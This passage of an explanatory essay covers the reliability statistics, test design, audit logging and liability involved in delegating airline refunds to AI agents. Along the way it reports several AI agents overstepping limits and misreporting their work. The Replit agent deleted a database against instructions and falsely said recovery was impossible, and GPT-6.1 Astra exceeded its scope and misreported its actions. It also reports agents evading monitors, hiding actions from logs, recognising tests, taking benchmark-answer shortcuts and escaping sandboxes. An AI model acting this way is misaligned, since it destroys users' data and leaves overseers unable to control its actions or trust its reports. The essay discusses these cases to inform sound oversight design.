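A clerk can notice problems that no rule covers, but has limited time. At two minutes each, checking 1,000 refunds takes about 33 hours. If 1 percent are wrong, a clerk who approves everything unread will still be right 99 times in 100 and will rarely see a reason to slow down. Sending the clerk only the cases that a rule can't settle saves time and makes each request more likely to need attention.

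The airline needs fewer clerks to review an agent's work when the agent's errors are easier to pick out, even if the agent is no more accurate. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's.

People can also approve bad work after checking it. In a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent, which Wang and colleagues also cite, participants felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. A clerk who sees only "refund 205 dollars, customer agreed" is unlikely to notice the missing passenger. The approval screen should show the booking record beside the proposed payment.

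Approving each step may not prevent a harmful result. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that users authorise a task, while software requests approval for single operations, and the harm may appear only in the combined outcome. For example, an agent might offer a dissatisfied customer a 40-dollar voucher in each of ten conversations. A clerk could reasonably approve every voucher, although together they cost more than the original refund. A limit on each customer's voucher total would prevent this, but only if someone thinks to set it beforehand.

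### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database while working for the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite instructions forbidding it. According to Huang, who draws on a report in Fortune, Lemkin had spent days building a product on top of a database of business contacts and had written important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives. It also created about 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told Lemkin that the lost data could not be recovered.

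Huang presents the incident as a series of operations that were each plausible but together caused harm. The deletion doesn't fit that description well, because removing more than a thousand records from a database in use is recognisable on its own. A rule could have blocked that one call or required approval for it. If the agent had worked on a copy of the database, Lemkin could have examined the changes before they reached the real one.

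The fake records are a better example of Huang's concern. Adding a user is an ordinary operation during product development, so a rule that permits it would probably have allowed each fake record. Detecting them would have required comparing the records with a source the agent hadn't produced. Users should also check backups directly, since Lemkin could have lost the data by believing the agent's false statement about recovery.

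Huang describes another incident in which the approval requirement existed only as a written instruction to the agent. A researcher at Meta told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her permission. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she ended the process by hand. A harness that held every deletion until she approved it would not have depended on the model's memory.

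## Deciding whether to delegate a critical task

Even with a check on every payment, some wrong refunds will get through. Before the airline lets an agent handle a task where an undetected error would be costly, it has to estimate how often such errors will happen, usually starting with a test, and compare the expected loss with the saving.

### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose the agent settles $n$ test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, a record like this has probability $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually ask how high $p$ could be before a clean record became surprising, meaning less than 5 percent likely. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the bound

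$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. After 100 clean cases, the failure rate could still be almost 3 percent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the number of cases needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,740. The test can also reject a good agent. An agent that fails once in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 cases. The airline can plan a longer test that permits one failure, but it has to choose the length and the failure limit beforehand. If it keeps testing until it gets a passing result, the bound no longer holds.

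Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a clean record is likely to continue. For an observer with no prior belief about the system, the chance that it gets through a further period $t$ after a clean period $t_0$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After an agent has processed 3,000 refunds without a failure, the probability that it will get the next 100 all right is about 97 percent, but the probability for the next 3,000 is only 50 percent. An airline that handles 3,000 refunds a week would have an even chance of at least one failure in the first week.

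### Repeating the same tasks

Rabanser and colleagues ran each of τ-bench's 26 usable airline tasks five times. Suppose an agent passed all 130 runs. If the runs are independent, the upper bound on its failure rate is 2.3 percent. If the agent always gets the same result on the same task, repeating a task adds no information, so only the 26 tasks count and the bound rises to 10.9 percent. For most agents, the bound lies between these two figures.

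If the airline can do only 130 runs, it would learn more about the overall failure rate by running 130 different cases once each than by repeating fewer cases. Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether the agent gives the same answer to the same case.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so a test predicts performance only if its cases are statistically representative of later use. If 2 percent of refund requests involve group bookings, a random sample of 26 requests has a 59 percent chance of containing none. A perfect score on such a sample would give no evidence of how the agent handles group bookings.

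### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If a system receives $K$ inputs per hour over a mission of $t$ hours, each input takes time $R$ to test, and the permitted chance of failure is $P$, then the expected time until the first failure appears is about

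$$D = \frac{RKt}{P}$$

The testing time $D$ is about 1.14 million years for a flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second and is allowed a failure chance of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 1.3 years of testing.

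Testers can run many copies of an agent at once, so cost is likely to limit them before time does. At ten cents a run, 3,000 runs cost $300, but the three billion failure-free runs needed to show a failure rate below one in a billion would cost $300 million. Someone also has to check whether each result is right, which, as Butler and Finelli note, often takes longer than producing it. A clerk who needs two minutes to check a refund would spend 100 hours checking 3,000.

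Most delegated tasks don't require aviation's standard. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) suggests 99.9 to 99.999 percent reliability for agents working alone in critical infrastructure. Demonstrating that would take between 3,000 and 300,000 independent cases without an error. This is feasible if a program can check the answers, but very expensive if people have to.

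Fixing each error as it appears improves a program less and less, because common faults appear early and the later ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a military command system whose developers repaired it after every failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate at that point. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and only another long period without failure can give confidence that it hasn't.

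A good record with similar projects justifies less confidence than one might expect. If an observer starts with no prior belief and sees a method succeed $n$ times out of $n$, the expected chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. By this formula, an airline that has safely delegated ten tasks would estimate its chance of success with an eleventh at 11 in 12, assuming the new task resembles the old ones. The same difficulty limits statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends such testing for its strictest safety level but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

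### Wrong answer keys and answers within reach

All these calculations assume that the test identifies failures correctly. If the 24 faulty tasks among τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks all marked correct work as failed, a perfect agent would score 52 percent. When Rabanser and colleagues removed these tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents they compared.

An answer key that accepts wrong work is more dangerous for someone relying on a clean record. If the clerk who prepared the expected refunds overlooked the second passenger in one booking and entered 205 dollars, an agent that made the same mistake would pass. If the checks catch only 80 percent of failures, the airline needs about 3,740 clean cases instead of 2,995 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the checks always miss one kind of failure, no number of clean cases can rule out that kind.

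An agent may also find the answers. Princeton audited the harness it had used for the GAIA questions and found three leaks:

- The file containing each question also contained the correct answer. The harness gave the agent only the question, but the agent could open the folder that held the whole file.
- The paths of attached files included the name "gaia-benchmark", which revealed that the agent was taking a well-known test.
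- Copies of the questions and answers were online, and in many cases the agent went straight to one.

The researchers removed the answers from the files and the benchmark's name from the paths, and blocked common websites that host GAIA. Their audit also found faults that had made agents look worse, such as a missing software component that caused every task with an Excel file to fail.

The airline can avoid most of this by testing on its own past refunds, which no website has published, and keeping the correct amounts on a machine the agent can't reach. It should read a sample of successful traces as well as failed ones, because METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's shortcuts in runs that would otherwise have counted as successes.

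### New models and changed tools

A test record applies to one particular combination of model, harness, tools and policy. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol*). An airline that processes 100 suitable refunds a day would need 30 of those 75 days to collect 3,000 test cases.

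An upgrade to the model could make the airline's agent worse even if nobody changed the harness, and the cause would be easy to overlook. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's interface drops the model's saved reasoning when a developer's program has edited the earlier conversation. A harness that shortens old messages to save space might therefore lose that reasoning, and runs in the MD5 experiment usually collapsed without it.

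To reduce the cost of retesting, the airline can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and have a clerk check only the cases where the results differ. This will find new mistakes in familiar cases, but not mistakes that both versions make. Princeton University recommends repeating tests at regular intervals as well.

### Agents that recognise a test

A test with correct answer keys and no leaks can still mislead if the agent behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

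thezvi concludes that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes further than the finding, which concerns two versions of one model. Signs of awareness also don't establish that the model acted differently because of them. On the other hand, a model might recognise a test and leave no sign of it.

Suppose an agent acts without the customer's explicit yes in 2 percent of the cases it takes to be real, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, the airline will measure a violation rate of 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true rate. A larger test would make this estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate.

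If an agent knows it is being tested, that probably affects some kinds of error more than others. The agent can choose to follow a rule more strictly during the test. It might also recheck its sums more often, but it can't choose to avoid every arithmetic slip.

The best remedy is to make the test match the job. The airline can give the agent live requests, hold its payments in the harness, and have a clerk settle each case independently. If the tools' replies look the same as in service, the agent has little evidence that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on a related method, which forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent.

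### Weighing the saving against the expected loss

Once the airline has an estimate of the error rate, it can work out whether delegation pays. Let $S$ be the saving per task, $e$ the error rate, $u$ the share of errors that get past the checks, $L$ the loss from each of those, and $C$ the cost of checking per task. Delegation is worthwhile if

$$S > e \times u \times L + C$$

Suppose an airline uses an AI agent to rebook passengers after cancelled flights, which saves 20 dollars of staff time per case. The agent makes an error in 2 percent of cases, and the airline's checks miss a fifth of those errors. Each missed error costs 5,000 dollars, for example because a family loses its seats on the last flight before a cruise. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 20 dollars per case, which cancels out the savings, so the airline loses money once it pays for the checks.

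The same agent would be profitable handling ordinary refunds. If it mistakenly pays 205 dollars instead of 370, the customer is 165 dollars short. Even if correcting the error costs the airline 500 dollars in total, the expected loss is only 2 dollars per refund.

Better checks can change the result. In the rebooking task, having a clerk spend two minutes reading each case would cost about a dollar per case at 30 dollars an hour. Even if the clerk caught only half of the errors that the other checks missed, this would prevent 10 dollars of expected loss per case.

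The airline doesn't know the true error rate, so a cautious manager would use the upper bound from the test. These are the results for the rebooking task if the agent made no mistakes in testing:

| Clean test record | Bound on error rate | Expected loss per case at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 26 tasks, only the tasks independent | 10.9% | 109 dollars |
| 130 independent runs | 2.3% | 23 dollars |
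| 3,000 independent cases | 0.1% | 1 dollar |

A perfect score on 26 tasks run five times each would therefore not justify delegating this task, even if all 130 runs were independent. The airline would need 149 independent cases without an error to lower the bound to the break-even rate of 2 percent.

Clean test cases can't be used to measure the share of errors that the checks miss, because they contain no errors to catch. The airline can measure that share by inserting wrong bookings. If its checks catch all of 50 inserted errors, the share they miss could still be 5.8 percent, by the same formula. The true share could be higher if the agent's own errors are harder to spot than the inserted ones.

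The formula leaves out three things. First, errors that the checks catch also cost money to repair. Second, clerks make errors too, so the airline should subtract the loss it would expect from theirs. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about robotic surgery. Human work there is known to be error-prone, so a moderately dependable robot could often lower the risk. Third, an average doesn't show how bad a single loss could be. In the rebooking example, an error gets past the checks in an average of one in 250 cases, so the airline has a 33 percent chance of at least one in its first 100 cases. It can afford to lose 5,000 dollars, but if one such error could bankrupt it or injure someone, a favourable average would not be a good enough reason to delegate.

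For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in their safety scores as a breach of a hard constraint. The airline could likewise set a maximum loss per action and per day, and delegate only tasks whose worst outcome stays within those limits. The daily limit matters because an agent that misreads a new policy may repeat the error with every customer until somebody notices.

### Reversibility and autonomy

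An error that somebody can undo costs less, but only if somebody finds it. Let $d$ be the share of missed errors that later checks find, and $v$ the share of the loss that the airline can then recover. The expected loss becomes

$$e \times u \times L \times (1 - dv)$$

For the rebooking task, the expected loss per case is:

| Share of the loss that the airline can recover | No later checks | Later checks find 80% of missed errors |
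|---|---|---|
| None | 20 dollars | 20 dollars |
| Half | 20 dollars | 12 dollars |
| All | 20 dollars | 4 dollars |

Being able to restore a booking helps only if someone compares the day's bookings with what customers asked for. A nightly comparison is too late to fix a mistake if the flight has already left. The airline could begin by delegating changes to flights more than a week away, where it has time to find and reverse mistakes, and keep same-day changes with its staff.

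Princeton University proposes the simpler rule that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. It distinguishes augmentation, in which a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, from automation, in which the agent's output is final. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. Before an agent moves from testing to real work, the organisation should set minimum scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. These should be higher for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant.

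In the formula, autonomy mostly affects $u$, because more errors get through without a reviewer. The rule therefore covers only part of the decision. An unsupervised agent that sorts customer feedback can be wrong one time in ten and do little harm, while one that drafts medication orders for a hurried doctor to approve needs to be much more accurate. The researchers also consider consequences, as their remark about the chatbot shows, and they cite IEC 61508, which ties the permitted failure rate to the severity of the outcome.

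The rule also depends on the reviewer catching errors, so the airline should test its clerks with inserted errors, as it tests its automatic checks, before treating their approval as a safeguard.

### A record that an outsider can check

If a customer disputes a refund a year later, somebody who wasn't there has to work out what happened. The agent's own summary is not enough for this. The harness should save each of the following as it happens, shown here for the couple who received 205 dollars instead of 370:

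| What the harness saves | Entry for this refund |
|---|---|
| Versions | The model, harness, prompt, policy and tool code in use that day |
| Authority | The manager who let the agent pay refunds of up to 1,000 dollars, and the date |
| Full input to each model call | The policy, the conversation and the booking, which lists two passengers |
| Raw output of each model call | The note "one passenger" and the request to pay 205 dollars |
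| Tool calls and results | The look-up and the payment, with times and the payment service's reference number |
| Checks | Each rule's result, and the data it used |
| Human decisions | The clerk who approved the payment, and what the approval screen showed |
| Later corrections | The payment of the missing 165 dollars, and who ordered it |

With these entries, an outside reviewer can see that the model had the correct booking in its input but wrote down the wrong number of passengers, so the error was a misreading rather than an invented fact or a database error. The reviewer can then look at why the payment went through. If the entry for the checks shows that the rule took the passenger count from the agent's note, the airline needs to correct the rule, whether or not it also changes the model.

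A reviewer can use the record of an agent's run to establish what information the agent had, what it did and which checks it passed. The reviewer can't replay the run exactly from the record, because the same input can produce a different output. The record also doesn't fully explain the decision, because the model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer, and some providers don't release all of that reasoning.

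An agent must not be able to alter the record. It also must not be able to stop the recording, as one agent that Rahman and colleagues studied could. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

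The airline can store the record on a separate system that accepts new entries but no changes. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that if an entry is deleted, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches. The outside reviewer should also start from the payment service's list and look for the airline's record of each payment, because starting from the airline's records would miss any payment that has none.

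Princeton University also recommends a system of incident reports, like the one in aviation, that assigns each failure to a dimension of reliability, such as consistency. The 205-dollar refund might be a consistency problem if the agent usually reads such bookings correctly, but the airline would have to rerun the case several times to find out.

### Liability and legal duties

A company may not be able to shift responsibility for a wrong answer to its agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Researchers at Princeton University treat the case as establishing that organisations answer for their agents' outputs, but it is a single decision, and courts elsewhere may reason differently. The researchers also mention New York City's official chatbot, which gave different and incorrect answers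 to ten journalists who had asked it the same question. Without a record of each conversation, an organisation couldn't tell which customer had received which answer.

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically (Article 12) and to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). Organisations that use these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 26). High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. They do not include ordinary airline refunds, so these articles would not normally determine what the airline records. Even if they did, a log kept for only the required six months would be gone by the time a customer complained after a year.

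The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked for advice on securing AI agents. In a March 2026 reply, the Princeton researchers argue that NIST's existing frameworks for cybersecurity and AI risk deal with attackers but don't fully cover agents that fail on their own. They ask NIST to standardise tests with repeated runs, reworded requests and deliberately introduced faults, and to publish separate guidance for fields such as health care and finance. They also say undo mechanisms are especially important when no person reviews an action first. These recommendations create no duties for companies.

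### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer faces a similar decision when it releases a model, but it doesn't know which tasks its customers will delegate. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found two main problems: the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

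Both problems increase the expected loss from delegation. An agent that exceeds its authority makes more serious errors, and one that misreports its actions makes errors harder to detect. OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help, so fewer people would have been watching for either problem. Jain described the decision as a trade-off, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation because the report gives no figures for how often the model misbehaved or what rate OpenAI would have accepted.

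OpenAI had also paused the training of its most capable models that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found unknown software flaws they could use to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, three days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

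OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the model as suited to customers' hardest projects. According to the passages of the system card that thezvi quotes, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although omitting an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action. The quoted comparison doesn't show how far OpenAI had corrected the earlier problems, because it is with GPT-6 Astra and not the shelved model.

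For an airline that uses GPT-6.2 Astra, a "refund completed" report is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong along the way. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI suggests that developers prompt the model to keep working when its assumptions are reversible, state what it assumed, and check in before any irreversible or destructive action. Such a prompt is only a written instruction, so it can't replace a harness that holds irreversible actions for approval.
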